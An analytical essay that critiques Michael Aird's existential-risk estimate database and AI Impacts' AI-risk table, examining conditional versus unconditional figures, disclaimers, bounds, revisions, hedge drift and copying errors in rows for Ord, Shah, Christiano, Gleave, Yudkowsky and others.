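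Under "Nuclear", Ord's 2% is next to a 2012 estimate by Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on nuclear winter. Oman put the probability of "the global human population of zero" between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a scenario in that paper in which 150 million tonnes of black carbon enter the atmosphere. Ord's estimate is 200 to 2,000 times higher, but it is conditional on any full-scale nuclear war in the next century, including one fought with weapons that don't exist yet. It also covers an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the two estimates could both be right.

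Aird thought Oman's figure was conditional, meaning the chance of extinction if the scenario happened, but he wasn't certain and noted that the context didn't make this much clearer. His reading is the more natural one, because Oman was describing what would result from the scenario. If we use Ord's 5% for the chance of a full-scale war and assume that every such war produces that much soot, the two readings differ by a factor of twenty. On Aird's reading, the risk of extinction by this route over the next century is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200,000. If Oman had already allowed for the chance of war, it would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

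A conditional estimate can also be used to check an unconditional one. The main sheet lists AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's estimate of about 5% for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by working against humans. The conditional sheet lists his estimate of about 70% for the same event if there is a "discontinuous takeoff", a sudden jump in what AI can do, though he said he was far less certain of this number than of his others. If both figures assume the same amount of safety work, they imply that he put the chance of a jump at no more than about 7%, because 70% of that chance can't exceed 5% even if gradual progress carries no risk. Anyone who thinks a jump is more likely than that has a specific reason to be more worried than Shah was.

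Some estimates are hard to put on either sheet. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew the great powers would not go to war with each other. The May 2020 copy lists this on the main sheet as a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. But the reduction is the difference between an unconditional estimate (17%) and one conditional on no such war (about 15%). It describes how much a great-power war contributes to the other risks, so a reader who added it to the rows for AI and pandemics would count the same danger twice.

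### What an unconditional estimate assumes about people

An unconditional estimate depends partly on how hard people will work to prevent the disaster. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said his 1 in 6 is his best guess at what will happen, allowing for people waking up to the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he thought the risk this century would be about 1 in 3. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which we will probably remove one and could basically remove both if we really tried. He expected the response to come mostly in AI and engineered pandemics, where near misses would make the danger impossible to ignore.

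Ord chose 1 in 6 as his key estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that people keep spending what they spend now, or that their efforts keep growing at the present rate. It could even mean no effort at all, though Ord agreed with his interviewer, Arden Koehler, that he didn't intend that. A best guess about what will happen avoids the problem, and Ord pointed out that this is what a probability normally means. He admitted that it also has a drawback, because an author who is urging people to act has to guess whether they will listen.

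This makes his figure hard to compare with others. Beard and colleagues usually assume that people go on reducing risk at the current rate, so the estimates they review should be compared with Ord's 33%, not his 17%. Aird's main sheet lists the 17%, and readers can't tell which of the neighbouring rows already include a future response. In most cases the estimators probably never thought about it.

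The May 2020 copy of the database lists Ord's 1 in 3 among the sources not included. A note there quotes the passage about two bullets from his book, questioning whether he meant it as an estimate or as something more poetic. That caution makes sense for the book, but in the interview Ord called 1 in 3 his best guess. A later version correctly lists the figure on the conditional sheet, with the interview as its source.

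Shah similarly gave an unconditional estimate of 5% and a conditional one of about 10% for the same catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future and who do much of the work on AI safety. Aird warned that both numbers were his own interpretation of comments Shah may not have meant very literally, and Shah later raised them. Still, both Shah and Ord expected human effort to roughly halve the risk, and the main sheet does not show this for either of them.

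### Whether unconditional figures can guide a decision

Two days after Aird announced the database, a commenter called ofer praised its sheet of conditional estimates, adding that one could argue the unconditional ones aren't directly relevant to decisions. Aird partly agreed. He thought the most useful estimates would come in pairs, such as the total risk this century if the effective altruism community did nothing about it, and the total risk if a decent fraction of its members devoted their careers to it. The difference between the two is the reduction in risk that the work would achieve.

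But Aird thought a single unconditional figure could still change what he did. If he learned that the risk from AI was a hundred times the risk from engineered pandemics, he would make different choices than if the reverse were true. He acknowledged that it also matters how easy each risk is to reduce and how many people are already working on it.

Ofer accepted the example but explained it differently. In Ofer's view, learning that AI is the larger risk is useful because it suggests that the risk *if we make no further effort* is also larger, so the decision really depends on the conditional estimate.

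Ofer was right about the logic. Suppose two risks each have an unconditional probability of 5%. The first would be 40% without the large effort that everyone expects, and the second would be 5% even with no effort. Abandoning work on the first would be a terrible mistake, but abandoning work on the second would not raise the risk. Aird's example works because differences in expected effort are unlikely to reverse a hundredfold difference. It would not work for comparing Ord's 10% for AI with his 3% for engineered pandemics, where the expected response could easily account for the gap.

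The rest of the exchange was about how people react to such numbers. Ofer imagined Alice telling a stranger, Bob, that there is a 5% chance we'll all die from some cause. Bob might decide that Alice is a crackpot, or he might believe her and conclude that nothing he does will help, because the 5% already allows for everything that he and everyone else will do. Ofer thought Bob was more likely to take the matter seriously if Alice gave him a 10% chance conditional on humanity not taking the problem seriously.

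Aird answered that Alice could tell Bob that her estimate is 5%, but that it would fall to 1% if people took the problem somewhat more seriously than she expects, and to below 0.1% if they took it as seriously as they should. He noticed that Ofer's version also needs a second number, because a 10% chance of disaster if humanity ignores the problem is compatible with a 10% chance if humanity does everything it can. Ofer replied that the disagreement might depend on how many people in Bob's position would talk themselves into dismissing the unconditional figure.

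Neither of them had evidence about how real readers react, but another comment under the same post provides a little. The commenter asked whether the probabilities in the database assumed that "all possible prevention measures are taken", in which case nobody could lower them. That is very close to the mistake Ofer expected Bob to make. Aird replied that the estimates on the main sheet were all unconditional, unless he had made mistakes, and that they would presumably be lower if people put in more effort than expected. He also quoted Ord's passage about business as usual. The reply cleared up the misunderstanding, but people who open only the spreadsheet won't see it.

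## The community database: offhand remarks, illustrations and numbers worked out by the compiler

Sorting a figure by its condition assumes that someone meant it as an estimate. Aird's database includes numbers from several people who had told their audience not to take those numbers seriously. He left out others because he doubted that anyone meant them as estimates. He calculated a few of the figures himself, so those rows credit people with numbers they never gave.

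### Numbers that came with a disclaimer

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, the AI alignment researcher said that alignment was "like 10% doominess". Asked what that meant, he said that the future is 10% worse in expectation because of our failure to align AI. He then said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." He said it was less than 50%, and he thought it was more than 10% if AI comes soon.

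Aird's row gives "~10%" and quotes Christiano's remark about making it up, along with his warning that he would give completely different numbers if asked again. Aird also kept Christiano's definition of the event, which matters because a future that is 10% worse in expectation doesn't have to mean a 10% chance of catastrophe. It could also mean a 20% chance of losing half the future's value. But the row leaves out the two limits, which are probably the most useful part of the answer. Without them, readers can't tell whether Christiano would also have accepted 2% or 60%, though the interview rules out 60%.

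Two more rows come from the same conversation. One is an estimate of how much "really nailing" part of AI safety work could improve the expected value of the future, which the May 2020 copy gives as 0.05. That presumably means 5%, but it has no percent sign and is in a column of percentages, so a reader could easily take it to mean 0.05%. The other is an estimate of the improvement one extra person could easily make, "one in 20,000 or something", or 0.005%. Christiano's warning applied to all of these numbers, and Aird repeated it beside each one.

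Stuart Armstrong's 2014 estimate comes from a video interview in which he gave chances that humanity would survive AI. Aird subtracted these from 100% and listed the results as "50, 40, or 33%". Armstrong first indicated a two-thirds chance of survival, then lowered it to 50% for an "actually superintelligent" AI and said it would be 60% for AI in general. The 33% therefore reflects an estimate Armstrong had already revised, while the 50% is the risk from superintelligent AI and the 40% is the risk from AI in general.

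Aird explained this in his notes, adding that he couldn't tell whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly. AI Impacts lists the same remark as "0.33 - 0.5" for humanity's non-survival in the context of artificial superintelligence. Going by Aird's notes, only the 50% was specifically about superintelligence, so the two figures aren't a range for a single event, though the entry reads that way.

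James Fodor gave the strongest disclaimer. As Aird quotes him, he thought nobody had enough information to make sensible quantitative estimates of these risks. He offered his own mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord and which considerations he had examined. His critical review of *The Precipice* put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 0.05%, against Ord's 10%. It put the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, against Ord's 3% for existential catastrophe.

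Fodor's AI estimate differs from Ord's partly because it covers a single route to catastrophe, leaving out misuse of AI and competition between powerful AI systems. AI Impacts makes this clearer than Aird's event column by describing the event as unaligned AI establishing permanent dominance over humanity. Aird also noted that Rohin Shah, commenting on the review, had criticised some of Fodor's inputs and given substantially higher estimates of his own.

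In the discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah also wrote that he wouldn't take his 90% chance of a good outcome too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. In terms of risk, Aird's 10% for Shah is therefore roughly 5% to 20%.

Shah's second reason for caution concerns his disagreement with the philosopher Will MacAskill. Their estimates were far apart, but after talking to MacAskill, Shah thought they agreed on almost everything except how to aggregate the considerations. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random AI safety researcher who also said 90%. If he was right, the gap between two estimates in a table is weak evidence of how differently the people who gave them see the problem.

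### What Aird left out

The database's sheet of omitted sources includes papers Aird hadn't opened yet, but for others he explained why he left them out.

| Source | What it contains | Aird's reason for omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, in a 2017 podcast | A 99.99% chance that an asteroid impact won't cause human extinction | Critch was probably just making a point, and it was unclear exactly what he was predicting |
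| A 2014 photo on Anders Sandberg's Flickr account | A whiteboard of estimates at the Future of Humanity Institute | Unsure how seriously anyone meant them |
| John Halstead's report for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving | Figures for total risk, nuclear war and AI | From a skim, a mixture of illustrations and other people's estimates |
| Spencer Greenberg's survey, from about 2017 | Answers from paid online workers and some effective altruists on extinction within 50 years | Less interested in the general public's estimates |
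| A press page from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography | A 1 in 20 chance of warming that causes "catastrophic damage or worse" by 2050 | The page seemed to imply extinction in places, but probably only through dramatic wording |
| Gregory Lewis's model of the value of reducing existential risk | The model's inputs | Probably assumptions chosen to illustrate a point |

Aird also left out Adam Gleave's answer to a question about the risk of harm from advanced AI, because he couldn't tell what level of harm it concerned.

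Omitting Critch's number was clearly right. Critch meant to reassure people, and "99.99%" was most likely his way of saying "almost certainly". But subtracting it from 100% leaves a 0.01% risk of extinction by asteroid, a hundred times Ord's estimate of 0.0001% for asteroids and comets over the next century. Including that figure in the database would have made Critch look unusually worried about asteroids.

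### Is there a rule behind both lists?

Aird's choices best fit a rule of including a number if he thought the person was reporting a belief, however shaky. Christiano's 10% was arbitrary, but it was his answer to a question about how bad things were. Lewis's inputs were there to make a model run, and Halstead's figures were examples or other people's beliefs. Disclaimers can't explain the choices, because Christiano and Fodor disclaimed their numbers far more thoroughly than Critch, who said he would bet on his.

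The rule doesn't fit Fodor's numbers well, because he explicitly said they were illustrative. Aird may have included them because Fodor calculated them from stated inputs, which Shah and others could then dispute. But stating inputs can't be a general requirement, since Christiano and Armstrong gave none.

A harder case is a 2017 article by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, which suggests that spending $100 billion on reducing extinction risk could plausibly lower it by one percentage point over the next century. Aird wrote that he wasn't sure where this fell between a "genuine guess" and a "number used purely for the sake of illustration". He had much the same doubt about the whiteboard, but included only Todd's number.

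The public surveys are missing because of who the respondents were, though they presumably meant their answers. Aird wasn't sure about this exclusion either, and wrote that perhaps he should include Greenberg's results anyway, or at least the answers from effective altruists. He invited readers who made their own estimates to link to them in the database's comments and note which earlier estimates they had seen. He thought it might be valuable to pool such figures from the "general EA public", meaning people involved in effective altruism. When a commenter, David Manheim, replied that Metaculus already did this, Aird agreed this was a good point. The database does include Metaculus forecasts, so it accepts estimates from members of the public who registered on that site but not from those who answered a survey.

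A stricter rule that admitted only serious estimates would have biased the AI section of Aird's database. In the May 2020 copy, Fodor's 0.05% is the only single figure below 5% in that section, and the only other entry that extends below 5% is Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0–10%. Someone who believes that nobody can sensibly estimate these risks can only give no number or give one with a disclaimer. If a compiler rejects numbers with disclaimers, the table leaves out these sceptics and includes only people who think the exercise is worthwhile.

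### Frank Tipler and the blank cell

In July 2020 Pablo Stafforini pointed out a remark missing from the database. In William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*, the physicist Frank Tipler says, "Personally, I now think we humans will be wiped out this century". Poundstone thought Tipler might be the most pessimistic of the "Bayesian doomsayers", writers who apply probability theory to the question of how long humanity will last.

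Aird added Tipler's quotation but, after some hesitation, left the estimate column blank. He considered interpreting it as a chance greater than 50%, but he wasn't confident that people who say "I think X will happen" mean that, because they may only mean that X deserves more attention. He was also less confident that people have thought for more than a few seconds about what they are predicting, and how likely it is, when they give no number. Tipler might have meant extinction, or only the end of civilisation as we know it.

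Aird recognized that the second reason also counts against much of what he included. He admitted that it's unclear what many of the numerical predictions are about, and that many of the people who made them described them as made up. He responded only that people might take their own statements even less seriously when they don't attach a number, and added that he could be wrong.

Leaving the cell blank was right, because any number in it would have been Aird's own estimate. However, the blank means that Tipler's statement can't affect a sort, an average or a chart, even though it is firmer than "I made up 10%". Whether someone's opinion affects these results therefore depends partly on whether an interviewer pressed them for a percentage, though Christiano volunteered one and then had to explain what it meant.

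A compiler can code such remarks without inventing anything by recording them as "more likely than not" with a question mark. Aird already accepted vaguer entries in the form of lower bounds. He might still have objected that it was too unclear which event was being predicted, since when another commenter asked for forecasts in more comparable formats, he replied that he would first work on clarifying what people were predicting.

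### Figures Aird calculated

Aird was much less cautious with two 2016 articles on the 80,000 Hours website. Peter McIntyre's article on nuclear security gave the risk of "a significant nuclear war in the next 200 years". Aird multiplied 2–20%, apparently the chance of such a war, by 30%, apparently the share of humanity's future potential it would destroy. He entered the result, 0.6–6%, as the amount by which the risk reduces that potential. He treated Roman Duda's article on climate change the same way, multiplying 0.5–10% by about 20% to get 0.1–2% for warming of more than 5°C in the next 100 years.

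Both rows include the warning "I may be misinterpreting his statement". Aird also wondered whether "200 years" in McIntyre's statement was a typing error, because 80,000 Hours usually discusses risks over a century. If McIntyre meant 200 years and the chance of war is constant, the loss from a war in the next 100 years would be roughly half as much, about 0.3–3%.

The calculations are reasonable, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from comparing the products with Ord's figures. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so McIntyre seems to be 6 to 60 times as pessimistic. They may not have disagreed much about the chance of war, though, because Ord's 5% for a full-scale war lies inside McIntyre's 2–20%. The large difference is in the expected consequences. Ord gave a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, while McIntyre, on Aird's reading, expected a significant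 war to cost 30% of it. Ord's 2% also covers only the complete loss of our potential, whereas McIntyre's 30% could include partial losses, such as a civilisation that recovers but with worse values.

Readers can check this because Aird put his multiplication in the notes. In that respect, the figures he worked out are better documented than Ord's 0.1%, whose factors are on other sheets. But the name in the estimator column is inaccurate. "McIntyre, as calculated by Aird" would have prevented anyone from quoting 0.6–6% as something McIntyre wrote.

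Aird read McIntyre as suggesting that a major effort could recover 30% of the loss from nuclear war, and Duda as suggesting 50% for climate change. He worked out the results but put them on the sheet of omitted sources. For nuclear war, the effort would raise humanity's expected potential from 94–99.4% of what it would be without the risk to 95.8–99.58%. He didn't know what counted as a major effort and was very unsure how to interpret the result, though he added that perhaps he should include it. He seems to have been willing to include a row that relied on one interpretation of a source, but not one that relied on two.

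The unit was unclear in Ord's estimate of climate change as a risk factor, meaning how much it adds to other dangers such as international tension. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord guessed "between about 0.1% and 1%", which could mean 0.1 to 1 percentage points or 0.1–1% of his total risk of 17% (0.017 to 0.17 percentage points). Aird chose percentage points because Ord had also said that climate change was a bit bigger as a risk factor than as a direct risk, which he put at 0.1%. That argument is convincing, and Aird quoted the whole passage so that readers could judge it.

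The nuclear section also has a row that is easier to misread than McIntyre's, though no compiler calculated its figure. David Denkenberger's model combined a yearly probability of nuclear war, from the 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues, with a survey-based estimate of the damage. He had sent the survey to 31 researchers and got seven responses, one of them his own. The model gave a loss of about 0.29% of the far future's potential *per year*. In the May 2020 copy, this row comes directly below 80,000 Hours' figure for a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century, "probably at or above 0.3%". The two numbers look almost identical, but 0.29% a year adds up to about 25% over a century.

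Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051% a year, about a sixth of Denkenberger's figure. For a 10% shortfall in world agriculture, Sandberg's version gives 0.00023% and Denkenberger's gives 0.15%, about 650 times as much. Because changing the inputs can change the result this much, the inputs deserve more attention than the result, but the database rows contain very little about them.

### Lower and upper bounds

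80,000 Hours also gives an estimate for extinction from all causes in the next century, "probably at or above 3%". It's hard to say how a compiler should record this, since someone who thinks the risk is 3% and someone who thinks it is 30% could both say it. Aird kept the words in the estimate column, so a careful reader won't mistake the bound for a best guess. Once somebody converts the column to plain numbers, only the 3% will remain, and the person who made the statement may look more optimistic than they were.

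The database lists the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of extinction risk over the next five centuries as "at or above 30%". The figure comes from his book *The End of the World*, where he wrote that the probability of avoiding extinction for that period was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". The conversion is correct if he meant 70% as an upper limit. But "perhaps as high as" could easily be a loose way of giving a best guess, in which case he gave no bound. The listed figure is also nearly twice Ord's 17%, but 30% over five centuries is only about 7% per century at a constant rate, well below Ord's estimate.

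Nick Bostrom's 2002 entry, "probably at or above 25%", has no time horizon. It is the chance that existential disaster "will do us in", apparently at any time, so even as a lower bound it can't be compared with the surrounding estimates, which cover a century.

Upper bounds can mislead in the opposite direction. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Aird's row lists this risk as "almost guaranteed to be below 0.007%" and likely less than 0.001%. If the yearly risk had been 0.007%, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 0.99993 to the power of 200,000, which is less than one in a million. At 0.001% the chance is about 14%, so our survival would be unlikely but not astonishing.

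Neither figure is a best guess. Over a century, 0.007% a year comes to about 0.7%, which is 70 times Ord's estimate of 0.01% for all natural risks. A reader who mistook the upper bound for an estimate would think that Ord, who co-wrote the paper, had contradicted himself.

### The Stern Review's assumption

The Stern Review's 0.1% a year is also close to an upper bound, because it was used to set a discount rate. A discount rate based on extinction risk gives people in the future less weight because they may never exist. At 0.1% a year, someone living a century from now counts for about 90% as much as someone living today, and at 1% a year for about 37%. A higher assumed risk therefore weakens the case for paying now to prevent climate damage later. Someone arguing for action on climate change who wanted to avoid the charge of rigging the result would choose a risk on the high side. This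 agrees with Rowe and Beard's explanation that Stern picked a figure his audience would not think too low.

The May 2020 copy has an unsigned note explaining why Stern's figure is missing. The note appears next to averages that someone else added, so that person, not Aird, may have written it. Either way, Aird treated similar figures the same way. Denkenberger had adapted another model to compare his work with work on AI risk, and Aird left out its AI figures because Denkenberger might have deliberately chosen high ones. A high estimate of AI risk weakened the case for Denkenberger's own projects, just as a high extinction risk weakened Stern's case for action on climate.

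By 2020, the 2016 report on global catastrophic risks had cited Stern's figure and the Cambridge table had listed it. An economist's allowance for uncertainty was therefore already being used as evidence of how likely humans are to go extinct, and leaving it out of one database couldn't change that.

### Hedge drift

Stern's figure underwent an extreme form of hedge drift, in which a claim's caveats gradually disappear as other people repeat it. The caveats make the claim easier to defend but less striking. In May 2021 Aird wrote that he would probably discuss hedge drift if he were writing his post again, because the database could cause it. He thought it "somewhat unfortunate" that the database draws more attention to people's numbers than to their precise phrasing and the context.

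*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* notes that even scientists often fail to pass on all the caveats in each other's work. This happens so regularly that some people may want it to happen, since they can make a modest claim and let others spread a bolder one that they never have to defend. It's hard to suspect Fodor of this, because he bluntly told readers not to take his numbers seriously. But his caveats still got lost in one of the compilations. Aird's row includes Fodor's warning, the limited scope of the estimate and the criticism of its inputs. The AI Impacts row has only "0.0005", the event and the title of Fodor's review, with a general warning about the whole table.

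CSER tells researchers not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts" and advises caution with such figures in highly public contexts, because people can easily sensationalise them. It worries that less scrupulous communicators will take over even responsible coverage.

Before making the database, Aird considered whether it might do more harm than good. He thought it plausible that having no public estimates would be better, because estimates anchor people and could damage the reputation of those working on existential risk. But a few estimates were already public, scattered across different sources, and people often cited a single one, such as the 2008 survey, sometimes as if it were the final word. He thought this was probably worse than the database for both anchoring and reputation, because people who see many estimates side by side can see how much they disagree and should become less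 certain. He also hoped the database would be a step towards a larger set of more trustworthy and independent estimates, which might justify it even if it did slight harm in the meantime.

David Kristoffersson, who worked with Aird at Convergence Analysis, supported the project but wrote that more estimates could be bad if low-quality ones somehow swamped the better ones. Aird tentatively agreed.

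The AI section shows both effects. Its figures run from 0.05% to 50%, a thousandfold difference, so a reader who sees them together is unlikely to treat Ord's 10% as settled, which is the benefit Aird wanted. But both ends of the range are weak as estimates. The low one is Fodor's. The 50% comes from Armstrong, whose number fluctuated, and from Buck Shlegeris, who gave his in a podcast and spoke of the probability of "existential risk" when, as Aird read him, he meant existential catastrophe. Fodor and Ord did disagree, so the uncertainty is real, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much they disagreed. Aird's argument holds for readers who look at the whole section with its notes. It is much weaker for someone who finds the section through a search and copies one row, because that person is again citing a single source, now without its original context.

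## The AI Impacts table: revised and superseded figures

AI Impacts took many rows from Aird's database, which it credits, but did not include his notes. The AI Impacts table has 25 rows for 15 people. Twelve rows date from 2020 or earlier, and eight of these match rows in the May 2020 copy of Aird's sheet. Three of the other four record answers by the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave that Aird had deliberately left out.

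Each row gives the estimator, the year, the event, the probability as a decimal, the source, and a yes or no in a column headed "Most Recent?". The table has no notes column. AI Impacts calls the page an early draft that is very incomplete and may contain errors. The page was last edited on 1 December 2023, so readers still see the draft.

AI Impacts limits the table to people who work in AI safety and keeps surveys on separate pages. The table therefore omits the 2008 Oxford survey and the 2017 survey of machine learning researchers, though Aird listed both alongside Ord's estimates. This separates individual judgements from survey medians, but it also leaves out most AI researchers.

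Copying also introduced at least one error. Aird described Ord's 20% as the chance that we don't "manage to survive that transition", being in charge of our future. In the AI Impacts row the event is "Humanity does not survive and is in charge of our future". The "not" there applies only to survival, so the row assigns a 20% chance to the impossible outcome that humanity dies out and is in charge of its future.

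### One column for two questions

AI Impacts says the "Most Recent?" column records both whether a figure is the person's latest public estimate that AI Impacts knows of and whether it is their best guess rather than a conditional estimate. A figure can meet one condition without the other, but the column allows only one answer.

A "Yes" seems to mean that the figure is both, and each of the 15 people has exactly one.

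A "No" is harder to interpret, because six of the ten mark conditional estimates and the other four mark older figures that the person seems to have replaced. In a May 2023 essay, for example, Andrew Critch put the chance of humanity not surviving the next 50 years at 80%, and at more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. The higher figure has a "No", although both come from the same essay. A reader who filters it out as outdated loses the best clue to how much Critch expected regulation to help.

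The table marks Rohin Shah's 2020 estimate "Yes" and his 2021 estimate "No" because the later one is conditional. Anyone who takes the column heading literally will think the years are swapped. Separate columns for "latest" and "conditional" would have prevented this confusion.

### Did the estimate change, or the event?

Four people have an older figure and a newer one that appears to replace it:

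| Estimator | Older row | Newer row |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021: 5%, existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced, planning, strategic AI | 2022: more than 10%, same event |
| Katja Grace | 2022: 7%, AI destroys the world | 2023: 19%, bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020: 50%, AI-induced existential risk | 2023: 25%, an "AI coup" |
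| Stuart Armstrong | 2014: 33–50%, humanity does not survive, in the context of superintelligence | 2020: 5–30%, AGI threatens humanity's survival or permanently curtails its potential |

Only Carlsmith's rows show a clear change of mind, because the event and the deadline stay the same while the estimate at least doubles. The table gives the new figure as a lower bound, "0.1+", so it doesn't show whether he had moved to 11% or 30%.

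Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, gave an estimate in 2022 and another, almost three times as high, within a year. The two are for different events, so she could consistently hold both. The 2023 event includes bad futures in which the world is not destroyed, which the 2022 event leaves out. But it covers only AI agents with bad goals and not, for example, people using AI to do harm.

Shlegeris's rows have the opposite problem, because they make him seem to have become half as worried. A coup by AI systems is only one way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and if he thought the other ways made up the remaining 25 points, he hadn't changed his mind. It seems more likely that he had become somewhat more optimistic, but the two rows aren't enough to establish that.

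Shlegeris's 2020 figure may also have been out of date when he gave it. In the same podcast, he put the chance of having good, cheap alignment techniques in time at about 30%. According to the passage Aird quotes beside that number, Shlegeris hadn't written his numbers down since he last changed his mind about many of the inputs.

Armstrong's 2020 estimate covers a wider event than his 2014 one, since it includes permanent damage short of extinction. A lower probability for a wider event would normally indicate a real revision. However, the 2014 figure was conditional on superintelligence existing, whereas the 2020 figure may already include the chance that nobody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across the board). This revision is therefore also doubtful.

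### How Rohin Shah's 5% stayed at 5%

Aird handled revisions differently, leaving the old number in the estimate column and describing the change in a note. Shah's estimate is the clearest example, though putting his statements in order takes some work.

In August 2019 Shah told AI Impacts that there was roughly a 90% chance of things going well without extra intervention by longtermists, which leaves a 10% risk. In the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he compared himself with Ord. Supposing that longtermists could halve the risk, he put his unconditional estimate at 1 in 20, which he called "very made up, even more so than the 1 in 10 number". Later in the exchange he wrote that he was pretty pessimistic about worlds where AI suddenly becomes much more capable, and that allowing for them should maybe add about five percentage points to his conditional estimate and four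 to his unconditional one.

Aird asked whether that made the unconditional estimate about 9%. Shah didn't dispute the arithmetic in his reply, but discussed whether people should still cite him as an optimist. He guessed that even at 5% he would be on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. The exchange quotes Ord's book, published in March 2020, and Aird's sheet already mentions the 9% on 20 May, so the revision probably took a few weeks.

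AI Impacts took its 5% from another source, the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, released on 15 April 2020. People record podcasts some time before releasing them, so this date doesn't show whether Shah spoke before or after he wrote the comment. But in the comments the 9% replaces the 5%. Unless he changed his mind back within weeks, 9% was his latest unconditional figure that spring, and the "Yes" beside the 5% is wrong.

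The "Yes" is also questionable under the other half of its definition. Aird notes that Shah described the 5% as his opinion "before updating on other people's views". The figure therefore reflected his own reasoning and may differ from his best guess after accounting for the many thoughtful people who disagreed with him.

Aird's sheet also has 5% in the estimate cell. There is a case for leaving it there, because Shah stated the 5% himself and the 9% was Aird's addition. But Aird put the result of his own multiplication in the cell for the 80,000 Hours article on nuclear war. His note does give the revision and the reason for it, and a second note does the same for the conditional figure, which rose from about 10% to about 15%. The AI Impacts table includes neither the revisions nor the reasons. The best arrangement would be a new row for the new figure, as AI Impacts has for Carlsmith, with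 a note like Aird's explaining what changed.

The event in Shah's 2019 row is also too broad. AI Impacts words it as "Things with AI do not go well", following the interviewer's question. In the comments, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that people were reporting the 90% under three different definitions of safety. If it applied to all of them, there would be almost no chance of a bad outcome short of extinction. Shah replied that a note near the start of the transcript limits nearly everything he said, including the 90%, to "adversarial optimization against humans", where an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. He hadn't expected the interview to become public and had worded his answers for an audience of three. AI Impacts conducted the interview, so it was well placed to use the narrower wording.

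Shah's 2021 row gives a 33–70% chance of human extinction "if literally no one tries to address problems with AI". The 10% from 2019 has a very different condition, that longtermists do nothing extra, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic. He regarded longtermists as one of many groups that would push for caution, and he expected people in general to be quite averse to risk. Together, the estimates suggest that he expected most of the protection to come from people other than longtermists.

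Aird's Metaculus row is also out of date. Its median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 dates from 3 July 2019, ten months before the copy of the sheet that contains it. Aird marked the row as one he hadn't properly read and that the Cambridge table included, so the date is presumably when the Cambridge compilers checked the site. Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions at any time, so a copied figure starts to go out of date at once. The date therefore belongs in the date column, but Aird's copy gives it only in the notes.

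### Adam Gleave's three ranges

Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts interviewed Gleave, then a PhD student at Berkeley, on 27 August 2019. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he thought there was a 60–70% chance that advanced AI, if people create it, would pose "a significant risk of harm" without additional safety efforts. He thought safety work would reduce that to 30–40% in the median case and 10–20% in the best case.

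Aird left these numbers out partly because the level of harm was unclear and partly because he couldn't tell whether they were the chance that harm occurs or the chance that AI poses a risk of harm. AI Impacts lists all three and gives the middle range a "Yes". According to its introduction, the probability column records the chance that AI development causes a very bad outcome.

Gleave's other remarks in the interview suggest that Aird was right. Gleave said he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would still work out okay without a safety community. Someone who thought there was a 60–70% chance of catastrophe in that situation would not say that. The remark makes sense only if "a significant risk of harm" means something much weaker, perhaps that there would be a real danger for somebody to deal with.

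He also explained why he was less worried than his colleagues. He didn't see why a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would necessarily kill everyone, since it would have to outwit all of humanity together and would start without legal protection or property. Yet his 30–40% is among the five highest "Yes" figures in the table, alongside Eli Lifland's 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI this century. Sorting the rows would therefore make him look like one of the most alarmed people in the field, although he is one of the more relaxed.

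The "Yes" is also a problem because all three ranges are conditional on people creating advanced AI. The row mentions the safety work but not this condition. By AI Impacts' own definition, none of Gleave's figures should have a "Yes".

Aird did use two other numbers from the interview, on his sheet for less extreme outcomes. Gleave gave a chance of about 10% that AI safety is as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes, in which case he thought there was probably nothing anyone could do. He also gave a 20–30% chance that researchers will solve the problem by default unless they are completely careless. These numbers are much easier to interpret than the ranges AI Impacts chose, and they better explain Gleave's optimism.

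### Yudkowsky's "~1"

AI Impacts attributes the highest figure in its table to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. It lists a probability of ~1 for AGI "killing literally everyone" and cites his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The table puts quotation marks around the event but not the number.

Yudkowsky's figure is a fair reading of an essay which argues that building AGI on the present course is close to certain death. But the row omits the condition about the present course and gives no deadline. Carlsmith's 5% covers everything that might happen by 2070, including the possibility that nobody builds such a system. Yudkowsky's figure seems to assume that somebody does, so it is more like the conditional estimates marked "No".

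"~1" is also less precise than it looks. It could mean 95% or 99.99%, and the chance of survival is five hundred times greater in the first case than in the second. Perhaps he wouldn't have cared about the difference, but a compiler who wants to use the entry in a calculation has to choose a specific value.

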